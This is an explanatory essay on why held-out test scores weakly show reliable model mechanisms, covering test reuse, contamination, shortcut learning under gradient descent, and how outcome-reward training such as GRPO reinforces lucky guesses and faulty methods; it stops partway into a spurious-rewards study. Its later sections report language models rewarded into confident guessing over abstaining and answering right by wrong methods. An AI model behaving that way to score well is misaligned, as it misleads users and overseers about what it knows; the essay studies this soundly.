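The test items must be drawn independently from the source for which the developer wants to know the model's accuracy. Sterkenburg (2026), in a second paper titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the example of a classifier that counts sea bass in pictures from an underwater camera, which photographs whatever swims past. If the 10,000 test pictures are 100 near-identical shots of each of 100 fish, they carry little more information than 100 pictures would, and the margin is closer to 23 points than to 2.3. Sterkenburg notes that experts disagree about how often real data meet the assumption of independent draws from the same source.

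The 95% also describes the procedure before anyone draws the test items. Once a developer has a particular score, the model's accuracy is either within the margin or it isn't, and Sterkenburg points out that moving from the guarantee to confidence in that score requires a further argument. One such argument, associated with the statistician Ronald Fisher, is that either the score is close to the truth or something improbable has happened. Another, associated with Jerzy Neyman, is that people who always trust such margins will rarely be wrong.

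A third assumption is that nobody used the test scores to build the models. In the strict version, which Grote and colleagues state, a developer can use a test set only once. To see why, suppose a thousand classifiers answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The best will typically score about 51.6%, well within the margin. The developer then looks at the scores, reverses every answer of each classifier that scored below 50%, and combines all thousand into a new classifier by majority vote. The voters are now right on about 50.4% of the test questions on average, and the majority vote is right on about 60%, but it will still be right on only half of new questions.

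That score is 10 points too high, over four times the margin for a thousand models. A thousand is the wrong count because the developer could have ended up with any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of reversed and unreversed voters, depending on the scores. Putting that number into the formula gives a margin of about 19 points.

### Reused and leaked test sets

Evidence from 2019 suggests that researchers' constant reuse of public test sets has inflated published scores less than one might expect. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for well-known benchmarks, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, even though the newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test. This finding is about how the models rank, and their scores can still drop if the new images are a little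 harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. A comparison of the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Similarity between models is one possible reason. If two models give the same answer to nearly every item, chance affects their scores in nearly the same way, so testing the second adds little risk. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* also cites an argument by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that analysts do less damage if they check only whether a new model beats the previous best and ignore any model that does not. Suppose a developer tests up to 1,000 models this way on 10,000 items and agrees in advance to stop after ten improvements.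 There are then about 10²³ possible sequences of results, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the margin for the final model is about 5.4 points.

*Contamination* is a different problem, which occurs when information about the test items gets into the model's development. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the items and answers 70% of the rest correctly, it will score 76%. A larger test with the same proportion of leaked items will give the same inflated score. Contamination is hard to rule out for models trained on much of the internet, and Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can still test such models on unseen data.

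Contamination can also be indirect. Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that researchers, strictly speaking, should not test a new design on a dataset if they have read a paper that uses it, since the paper may have influenced their choices. Few could follow this rule, because much of the field relies on the same handful of datasets. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports a related criticism from others that competition over benchmarks encourages researchers to build models that exploit quirks of the data.

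### Why a pass is weak evidence of a reliable mechanism

Even a clean test does not show which mechanism a model uses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and that researchers consider the benchmark "solved". Any mechanism that gets those digits right could produce that score. Hoeffding's formula depends only on the number of models, the number of items and the accepted risk, so the margin is the same for a shortcut as for a reliable mechanism.

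Passing a held-out test can be very weak evidence that a model has a reliable mechanism. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a reliable mechanism or a shortcut, and that reliable mechanisms pass the test with probability 0.99 and shortcuts with probability 0.97. By Bayes' theorem, a pass raises the probability that the model has a reliable mechanism from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.97), or about 50.5%.

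If repeated tests were independent, a model would have to pass 145 in a row to raise the probability that its mechanism is reliable to 95%. But they may not be independent. Perhaps 97% of shortcuts are accurate enough on this source to pass every time, and the other 3% never pass. If 99% of reliable mechanisms also pass every time and 1% never pass, the first pass raises the probability to 50.5% and later passes don't change it.

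Now suppose the developer changes the conditions so that reliable mechanisms pass with probability 0.95 and shortcuts with probability 0.05. If the two were equally common in the pool, one pass raises the probability of a reliable mechanism from 50% to 95%. As in Boyce's argument about Clara, the result also depends on how common each was before the test. If shortcuts were nine times as common as reliable mechanisms, a pass raises the probability of a reliable mechanism from 10% to only about 68%.

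The shift also has to affect the shortcut. If half the shortcuts rely on something that stays the same under the new conditions, and so still pass with probability 0.97, a shortcut's overall chance of passing is 0.51. A pass then raises the probability that the model uses a reliable mechanism from 50% to only 65%.

### Accuracy, justification and knowledge

Philosophers who study knowledge have a version of this problem. According to *process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that has a high probability of producing true beliefs. Vandenburgh observes that for a person who believes whatever a model outputs, that probability is the model's accuracy over the relevant situations.

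Whether a model counts as reliable depends on which situations are relevant, since a model like the cow-and-camel classifier is reliable only on pictures from its original source. Grote and colleagues describe Buijsman's proposal that a process needs to be reliable only over a local range of circumstances similar to the actual one. That range must be wide enough to rule out an accidental connection between input and output.

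Vandenburgh argues that even a model that is accurate in practice can fail to give its users knowledge. For example, a hospital might use a Covid detector trained on two collections of chest x-rays, one from patients with Covid and one from patients without it. The collections also differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders, and the detector relies partly on this. Its diagnoses might be mostly right, but a correct one would depend partly on luck in how the patient was positioned.

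Vandenburgh compares this to a puzzle about legal evidence. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus in every such case would usually be correct, but most people think it would be wrong to hold the company liable on that basis, or to stop looking for witnesses. Vandenburgh concludes that acting on a belief without further inquiry requires knowledge, and that users should not fully trust a model that cannot provide it.

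On this account, the hospital's belief lacks *safety*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong or, in philosophers' terms, if it is true in all the nearby possible worlds where the person still holds it. Unlike reliability, safety applies to one belief at a time. Suppose a detector correctly diagnoses 99% of a hospital's patients but gives random diagnoses for scans from one old machine. It is reliable overall, but none of its diagnoses from that machine is safe, including the correct ones.

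A detector's reliability depends on where it is used as well as on its mechanism. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it diagnoses Covid in every patient with either disease and in nobody else. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 99% of its Covid diagnoses are right, but with 50 SARS patients, only two-thirds are. Vandenburgh holds that where SARS is common, even the correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

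A model can be safe even if it uses an irrelevant feature. In Vandenburgh's example, a model receives x and an irrelevant y, each either 0 or 1, and must report the value of x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, y affects the calculation but never the answer. It would be a mistake to inspect this model and reject it for using y.

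It is hard to decide which possibilities are nearby. Pixels are a poor guide, because moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but almost nothing that matters. Vandenburgh suggests using probability for the SARS case, so that a SARS patient is a distant possibility where the disease is rare. But Vandenburgh also judges a gull detector unsafe if it would mistake a warbler in front of water for a gull, even where such scenes are so rare that the detector is very reliable. These two verdicts are hard to reconcile if rarity alone makes a possibility distant. The safety condition therefore has the same problem as reliabilism, because someone still has to choose which situations count.

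### Whether a track record is enough

Computational reliabilists think a good enough track record can justify trust without any of this. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. He was suggesting speakers at a mathematics conference had overrated the importance of provably good learning algorithms.

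Airline passengers rely on aircraft safety records, but engineers also understand how the aircraft work, and investigators examine crashes in detail. The records cover decades of flights in varied weather, at different airports and with different loads. A model's score on 10,000 examples from one source covers a much narrower range of conditions.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone, which he calls "brute inductive" evidence, cannot justify belief that a deep learning model is reliable. Deep learning's overall record does not help, because nobody can count the failed attempts. A single model's record on held-out data is also insufficient, partly because models with equal scores can behave very differently in use. Duede still believes scientists can be justified in trusting such models, but thinks philosophers need a new account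 of why.

His other reason is that many real sources contain a great variety of rare cases. If there are a thousand kinds, each making up one example in 100,000, they account for 1% of the data, but a test of 10,000 items will miss about 900 of the kinds entirely. Hoeffding's margin still holds, because it applies to counts of right and wrong answers however the rare cases are distributed. Failing on all of them would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. The objection matters when a single rare mistake could do great harm, as in medicine, because average accuracy leaves out what the user most needs to know.

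A long and varied record can also mislead. Scorzato points out that physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries, in every circumstance they could conceive of, before discovering that the laws do not always hold. Engineers still use them for bridges and cars. A track record seems enough for a model that filters junk email, because its mistakes do little harm and its owners can watch for changes in the mail. A track record justifies much less trust where conditions may change unnoticed.

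### When someone checks every answer

The mechanism matters least when someone can check each output independently. Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), distinguishes between using a model to find an idea and using it to justify one. In his example from knot theory, researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to its signature, an algebraic property, so they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which suggested that a relationship existed. The researchers then identified the three geometric properties that most influenced its accuracy and used them to formulate a conjecture.

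Mathematicians accept a theorem because of its proof, so they didn't need to rely on the network's 78% accuracy, which would be a poor reason to believe one. The proof would be just as good if the network had relied on a shortcut.

The same holds when AI writes the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's system had solved under 10% of the problems it received. That success rate would be very poor for a classifier, but it doesn't affect whether any particular proof is valid.

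Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Impagliazzo and Paturi hypothesized that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, so that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm would need about 2^(cn) steps.

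As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm replaces c with a quantity proportional to log log n/√(log n). This quantity shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be right. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which proves a slightly slower running time but still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

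Before this, confidence in the hypothesis rested partly on a track record. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), from the same blog, contains notes written two years earlier on why people believed two similar conjectures about other problems. The first reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which the notes call "not mathematical evidence". A proof that a computer has checked step by step does not depend on the track record of the person or system that produced it.

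Lean confirms that a proof's steps lead to the theorem written in the file, but as the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* stresses, it cannot guarantee that the written theorem means what the mathematician meant. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives an example. Both companies' Lean proofs measured running time on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out that the step between the two was informal, and in November he reported computer checks that closed the gap. Reading a theorem's statement is still far less work than reading its whole proof or working out how the model found it.

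Most uses of AI have no equivalent of Lean. Scorzato lists drug discovery and code suggestion among the tasks where people can check a model's proposals by other means, but notes that people can't do this with safety-critical systems that must act in real time. Checking outputs also catches only the errors that appear as outputs. A bank can investigate every payment its model flags as suspicious and still not know how many suspicious payments the model missed.

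## How gradient descent comes to rely on shortcuts

Testing only helps us decide whether to keep or discard a finished model, while gradient descent changes how the model works. It adjusts each of the numbers inside the model, called *weights*, according to how a small change to that number would affect the training error.

Two rules that give the same outputs on every training example have the same training error, even if they differ on other inputs. Training may still favour one, because some rules lower the error sooner than others as the weights change.

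### Comparisons with evolution and breeding

Gradient descent calculates how to change a network's weights to reduce its error. Natural selection, to which people often compare training, can favour a useful mutation only after it has arisen at random. In a network with a million weights, a small random change typically alters the error about a thousandth as much as a calculated change of the same size, and half the time it makes the error worse.

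In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to evolution to argue that training will not reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend. They point out that evolution favoured reproduction yet produced people who use contraception. One reply is that selective breeding is a closer comparison, because breeders choose the conditions and the standard for selection, as developers choose the training examples and the measure of error. Dogs, for example, became good at living with people because breeders selected them for that.

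However, breeding has the same limitation as training. If a shepherd always whistles and raises an arm at the same time, a breeder who watches the dogs work cannot tell which dogs follow the whistle and which follow the arm. Gradient descent can adjust a model far more precisely than a breeder can adjust a dog, but it has no more information about situations that never came up.

### A worked example with two features

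Suppose a model has to tell cows (y = +1) from camels (y = −1) using two numbers from each photograph. The first, x₁, describes the animal's shape and always equals 0.2y. The second, x₂, describes the background. It equals y in 95% of photographs and −y in the other 5%. The model computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative.

Multiplying the score by y gives the *margin*, m, which is positive when the answer is right. The margin is 0.2w₁ + w₂ for ordinary photographs and 0.2w₁ − w₂ for exceptions. *Logistic regression* defines the error on each example as log(1 + e^(−m)), so each example changes a weight in proportion to the product of y, the weight's feature and 1/(1 + e^m). This last factor is ½ when the weights are zero, approaches 0 as the model becomes confidently right about an example, and approaches 1 as it becomes confidently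 wrong.

With both weights at zero and a step size of 1, the first step raises w₁ by ½ × 0.2 = 0.10 and w₂ by ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45. The second increase is 4.5 times as large, although shape is the better predictor. The weight on shape grows more slowly because the values of x₁ are small. Multiplying x₁ by five would add no information, but the first step would then raise w₁ by 0.50. So how fast a model learns a feature depends on both how well the feature predicts and how it is represented in the data.

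| Steps | Weight of shape | Weight of background | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy when background is always reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 95% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

For about 600 steps, the model gets every exception wrong. A developer who stopped at step 500 would have a background classifier that scores about 95% on held-out data.

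The exceptions eventually correct the model's reliance on the background. By about step 60, the model confidently classifies ordinary photographs correctly and exceptions incorrectly, so each exception affects the weights about 19 times as much as an ordinary photograph. Because exceptions make up 5% of the photographs, the two groups' effects on the background's weight now cancel out, and it stops rising. Both groups still raise the weight of shape, which slowly overtakes that of the background.

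If the 5% of exceptions are missing, every photograph raises the background's weight five times as fast as shape's weight, for as long as training lasts. Both weights grow indefinitely, but scaling them so that every margin is 1 gives about 0.19 for shape and 0.96 for background. When the background reverses, the margin becomes 0.2 × 0.19 − 0.96, or about −0.92, and the model gets every photograph wrong.

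### Where training ends up if it never stops

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result that covers both versions of the example. If some weighted sum of the features can classify every training example correctly, the weights keep growing under gradient descent on the logistic error, but their proportions converge to those of the *maximum-margin* solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

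With the exceptions present, 0.2w₁ + w₂ and 0.2w₁ − w₂ must both be at least 1. Any weight on the background (w₂) helps one group and hurts the other, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0, which doesn't use the shortcut. Without the exceptions, only the first condition applies, and the smallest solution is about w₁ = 0.19 and w₂ = 0.96.

Convergence to the maximum-margin solution is extremely slow. Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps the error shrinks roughly as 1/t, but the distance from that solution typically shrinks only as 1/log t. In the example, the background still contributes 15% as much to the score as shape does after a million steps.

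Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied almost the same two-feature task. They proved that the model's reliance on the shortcut fades more slowly when the shortcut correlates more strongly with the label. They also tested this in neural networks, starting with pictures in which an added cue matched the label in exactly half the cases. They then copied the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies didn't change the maximum-margin solution, but they made the networks rely more on the cue.

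Regularization can make the problem permanent. A common form is *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights. If the error in the example includes a penalty of 0.005(w₁² + w₂²), the weights settle at about 2.1 for shape and 2.2 for background. Shape then adds only 0.43 to the margin, so the model gets every exception wrong however long training continues. Because shape has small values, the model needs a large weight to use it, and the penalty discourages large weights. With a penalty a tenth as large, shape would outweigh background. Weight decay has also changed which rule small networks learn for classifying strings of parentheses.

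### Simplicity bias

In the example, both rules are equally simple, since each uses one number. Real shortcuts are often much simpler than the intended rule, as when a model classifies a photograph by its colour instead of the animal's shape. The tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules is called *simplicity bias*, and until about 2020 researchers mostly discussed it as an advantage.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that networks can ignore a useful feature entirely when a simpler one also predicts the class. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. In one dataset, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one always with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four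 standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping in photographs from the wrong class did not change their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when only the photographs identified the class.

In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of several complex features was always right. The networks still used only the simple one and scored about 95% on held-out data. When that feature was removed, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Training had led the networks to rely on the simpler feature over more accurate ones, even though this lowered their ordinary test score.

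The complex features in these tests were artificial, with the two classes alternating in bands along a line. Shah and colleagues only conjectured that the result holds more widely. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in real images, where networks that classify textures learn from a few coarse patterns even though many fine-grained patterns together would predict better.

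### Gradient starvation

One explanation is that an easily learned feature removes the training signal for learning other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*, and Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second.

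In the two-feature example without exceptions, the model becomes confidently right about every photograph as the background's weight grows. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) then shrinks, and both weights almost stop changing. After 1,000 steps the weight of shape is about 1.3, whereas it would have been about 18 if the background had been absent from the data. Shape predicts the answer equally well in both cases, but using the background has already removed most of the error that would have increased shape's weight.

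Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network to separate two curved groups of points, and it learned a curved boundary. When they moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only one of the two dimensions and put its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and several other common regularizers did not help. Penalizing large outputs instead of large weights restored the curved boundary, because growing more confident in one feature then reduced the loss by less.

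Their proof covers two features in a very wide network, simplified so that its output changes linearly with its weights. They also point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature remains reliable, because starving the weaker features prevents the network from learning patterns that exist only in its training data.

### When a model can memorize the exceptions

In the example, including some cows on sand and continuing to train makes the model abandon the shortcut, because it has no other way to get these exceptions right. Real photographs, however, contain thousands of irrelevant details that a model can use to memorize individual pictures.

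Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added such details to a similar task. Their data had a feature that was always right, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and ten times as large, and 298 features of pure noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples until it classified all of them correctly and its training loss was about one billionth. On new data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, the model scored below 40%, worse than guessing.

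They proved that in such conditions the maximum-margin solution itself depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. A small weight on the shortcut classifies about 900 examples correctly, and weights on the noise correct the other 100, which are the exceptions. This is possible because each example's noise matches itself far better than it matches any other example's. Squaring one example's 298 noise values and adding them up gives about 298, whereas multiplying them by another example's values and adding up typically gives about 17, positive or negative. The model can therefore add each exception's noise pattern to its weights, which corrects that exception without changing the results for ordinary examples much. This takes smaller weights than relying on the perfect feature, but the memorized noise doesn't help the model classify new exceptions.

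Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related cause. In real image data, classifying more pictures by the object takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection includes more difficult cases. If the model classifies most of the pictures by the background, it has to classify only a minority by the object, so using both again needs smaller weights overall.

To discourage shortcuts, Puli and colleagues changed the definition of error so that training favours equal margins on all examples. A model that relies on the shortcut has large margins where the shortcut holds and small ones where it fails, whereas the perfect feature can give every example the same margin. The change reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, without labels showing which examples contained the shortcut. The method depends on the right answer being fully visible in the input, as hair colour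 is in a portrait, which is not the case for many medical predictions.

### Why the same bias is thought to help

Simplicity bias is also the usual explanation of why neural networks generalize. Suppose a task's input is ten yes-or-no values and its output is a yes-or-no answer. There are 1,024 possible inputs, and a model trained on half of them must predict the answers for the other 512. Exactly 2⁵¹² rules fit the training data perfectly, and on average they get only half of the remaining answers right. A large enough network could represent any of these rules. Since trained networks often do much better than chance, something must favour the rules that generalize.

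Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied yes-or-no tasks of this kind in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their complexity, so a rule chosen uniformly at random would nearly always be complicated. They found that the networks' built-in bias toward simple rules exactly offsets this growth. Using this bias together with data that have a simple structure, they accurately predicted which rules the trained networks would learn.

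Maximum margins provide a second explanation. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how statistical theory guarantees that rules with large margins do well on new data from the same source. The two explanations sometimes conflict. Shah and colleagues trained networks that learned simple boundaries with small margins, even though boundaries using more features would have had larger margins.

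It is also uncertain how much of the bias toward simple solutions comes from gradient descent. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* cites evidence that training methods that don't use gradients also find simple solutions. One proposed reason is that far more weight settings produce simple rules than complex ones, so almost any search would find simple rules first. If so, replacing gradient descent would not remove the bias.

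These explanations concern new data from the same source, where a simple shortcut generalizes very well. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that developers should therefore be suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve, and engineers failed for decades to reproduce it, so if a tiny network appears to solve a vision problem, it has probably found a shortcut. The paper proposes training a small network first, to detect shortcuts in a dataset.

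This seems right for recognizing animals, but it would be poor advice as a general rule, since some hard problems have short solutions. A preference for simplicity favours the reliable rule only when that rule is simpler than the available shortcuts.

### When training favours the general rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They treat a network as if it were trying to describe its training answers in as few bits as possible. The total cost of using a rule is

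(bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per example because the rule predicts imperfectly)

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose the reliable rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut is cheaper overall until N reaches 10,000, and then the reliable rule wins. More varied data bring the change forward, because a shortcut that fails in some settings costs more per example.

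More data can also make a model less reliable. The best predictor for a given source may combine the reliable feature with complicated clues about where each picture came from. With enough data, the gain in accuracy from these clues outweighs the complexity they add, so the model learns them and then fails on pictures from somewhere new. The theory therefore predicts that networks use the reliable rule within a range of dataset sizes, large enough to rule out simple shortcuts but too small to favor complicated ones.

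Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and, in some versions, small watermarks that a network had to memorize. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, though the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch. To make the predictions, Marty and colleagues had to estimate how many bits each rule would take by training networks on data in which only one feature was useful and measuring how quickly the networks learned it. This requires knowing the competing features in advance, and they acknowledge that real features are often harder to separate.

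*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) complicates the usual advice to balance the data so that a shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if the model got all 2,048 test cases right at any checkpoint. The shortcut gave the wrong answer in every test case.

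| Share of training examples where the shortcut works | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs succeeded | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

An attention head is a component that combines information from different positions in the input. The smaller models did best on balanced data, and the larger ones did best when the shortcut nearly always worked.

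Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger models learned the shortcut quickly, after which the ordinary examples had little further effect and the exceptions dominated training. The same thing happens in the two-feature example around step 60. But the exceptions also came to dominate training in the one-layer models, which kept using the shortcut, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Chou and Hoang also note that their evidence is correlational, because they did not intervene on the process directly. A shortcut that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task is no better than guessing, so the failures on balanced data probably reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the influence of the shortcut.

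With four times as much weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the larger model still succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later went back to the shortcut. Looking only at the best result from each run would have missed this reversal.

The choice of optimizer also affects which features a model learns. Developers usually train large models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the change to each weight. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Rich and the Simple* that on one artificial task, plain gradient descent learns a straight boundary from a single feature, while a simplified Adam learns a bent and more accurate boundary from two features. The simplified version uses only the sign of each calculated change, so the model learns a feature with a weak signal as fast as one with a strong signal. Adam also did better than plain gradient descent on six standard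 datasets with known shortcuts.

In the two-feature example, this method raises both weights equally at first. With the exceptions and a step size of 0.1, shape overtakes background after about 90 steps, because the steps do not shrink as the error does. Without the exceptions, the two weights stay equal, so shape adds only a fifth as much to the score as background does, and the model still gets every reversed photograph wrong. Adam also made no difference in the small experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, so it seems to weaken the bias in some tasks without removing it.

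Evidence on scale is also mixed. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that larger networks seem to have an additional simplicity bias that helps keep them from fitting noise. Chou and Hoang's second layer helped on unbalanced data but hurt on balanced data. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, and it relied on the shortcut, although other researchers have blamed shortcuts on models having more weights than training examples.

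### How far the theory reaches

The proofs show that a model can rely on a shortcut even when a perfect feature is available, the data include exceptions to the shortcut and the training error is almost zero. A perfect training record therefore does not show that a model found the perfect feature. Nagarajan and colleagues also identified several separate reasons why models rely on shortcuts in very simple tasks, so a single fix is unlikely to work for real tasks.

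The proofs do not predict what a particular large model will learn. Most assume a linear model or a network simplified to behave like one, whereas large language models are far from linear. Some describe only what happens after unlimited training, but many large language models are trained on most of their text only about once. Developers also often train these models further with outcome rewards, which the proofs do not cover.

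Some predictions about the order of learning do hold for language models. Biderman and colleagues report that these models first match the frequencies of individual words, then of pairs, and then of groups of three. They also report that OpenFold, a reproduction of AlphaFold 2, seemed to learn the three dimensions of protein structures one after another. This looks like a form of simplicity bias, but it is unclear which existing theories, if any, would have predicted it.

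Developers can predict a large model's average error quite accurately by extrapolating from smaller models. They have no comparable method for predicting which rules the model will learn to reach that error. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the random choices made at the start of training can be enough to change those rules.

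## How rewarding correct answers can reinforce lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

Developers often finish training a language model with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer of a solution that may be thousands of words long. When a program can check that answer, as in much of mathematics, developers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. One score serves as feedback on the whole solution. Working out which parts deserve credit for the result is the problem of *credit assignment*, and a widely used training method avoids it by giving every part the same credit.

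### Eight attempts at one question

The method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe in a survey of 58 studies. For each question:

- The model writes several attempts.
- A checking program gives each attempt 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
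- Gradient descent makes the contents of attempts with positive advantages more likely, and the contents of those with negative advantages less likely.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt has the same advantage.

Suppose a model attempts a four-option question eight times, knows nothing about the topic, and guesses correctly twice. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If one of the lucky attempts uses an invented formula, training makes that formula more likely, along with the rest of the attempt. Training also makes sound steps less likely if they appear in an attempt that goes wrong only in its last line.

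The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43 here), which changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Which habits survive averaging

Much of this bad feedback cancels out over many questions. If the correct letter varies at random, training pushes the model towards B on one question and D on another, and no letter gains in the long run. The invented formula also gains nothing on average if it appears with right answers no more often than anything else the model writes. But if training repeats a question, it pushes the model in the same direction each time, and the model can memorize the answer.

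Training updates that favour the same habit on different questions add up. Suppose C is the right answer to 40% of the questions and each of the other three letters to 20%. A model that picks letters at random averages 0.25 points per question, but its guesses of C average 0.40. Training therefore makes C more common, until the model always answers C and scores 40%. Always answering C would also score 40% on a held-out test with the same imbalance.

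The habit of guessing instead of abstaining also survives training. Suppose four of the eight attempts guess and four answer "I don't know". If one guess is right, the group's average score is 0.125. The right guess then has an advantage of +0.875, while the three wrong guesses and the four abstentions each have −0.125. The four guesses have an average advantage of +0.125, so training favours guessing over abstaining. No question favours abstaining, because if every guess is wrong, all eight attempts score 0 and nothing changes.

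Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Under such grading, a blind guess at a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under any grading of this kind. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess.

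Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors. With a penalty of one third of a point, a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × ⅓ = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. A model that can rule out two of the options would still gain by guessing, since it would score 0.33 on average. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t, so discouraging answers that are less than 75% likely to be right requires a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues also want the threshold stated in each question, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

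A penalty for wrong answers does not discourage a model from reaching right answers by a poor method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards teach models to guess an answer and then check it, because this gets more reward than giving up and as much as deriving the answer. For example, a model might solve an equation by trying whole numbers until one works. Its answer would be correct, but the method would fail on an equation with no whole-number solution. The conjecture still needs testing in a controlled training experiment.

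### Random rewards that raised test scores

If the updates from a random answer key cancel out, rewarding attempts by coin toss should teach a model nothing. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The study trained the model using GRPO with five rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

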